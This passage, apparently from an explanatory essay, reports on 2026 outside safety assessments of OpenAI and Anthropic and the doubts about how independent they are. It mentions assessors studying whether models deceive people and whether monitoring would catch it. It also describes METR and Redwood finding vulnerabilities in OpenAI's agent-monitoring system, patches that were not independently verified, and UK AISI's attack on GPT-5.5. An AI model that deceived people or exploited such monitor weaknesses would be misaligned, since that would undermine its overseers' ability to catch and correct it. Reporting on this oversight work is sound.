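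Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual researchers and the staff they can meet. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own account confirms that OpenAI must approve Transluce's team. thezvi welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall well short of the pledge, and he reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agree. OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety project, which may also make current staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

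The pilots also have little to do with the flaws that ordinary users face. OpenAI's assessors will study whether its models deceive people, whether training encourages that, and whether monitoring would catch it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons. None of these assignments includes checking whether last month's leak from a connected inbox has been fixed. METR's broad access at Anthropic might let it check, if it chose to spend time on that.

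The trial at OpenAI that summer is the clearest evidence of how fixes are handled in practice. One researcher each from METR and Redwood worked on site between 21 July and 11 August and found several vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was published on 22 October. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but according to CNA, METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

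The same thing had happened in April with UK AISI and GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the model was safe. This is slightly overstated, since other outside testers had tried the launch version. But UK AISI worked there by invitation and had no power to delay the release so that it could repeat its attack first.
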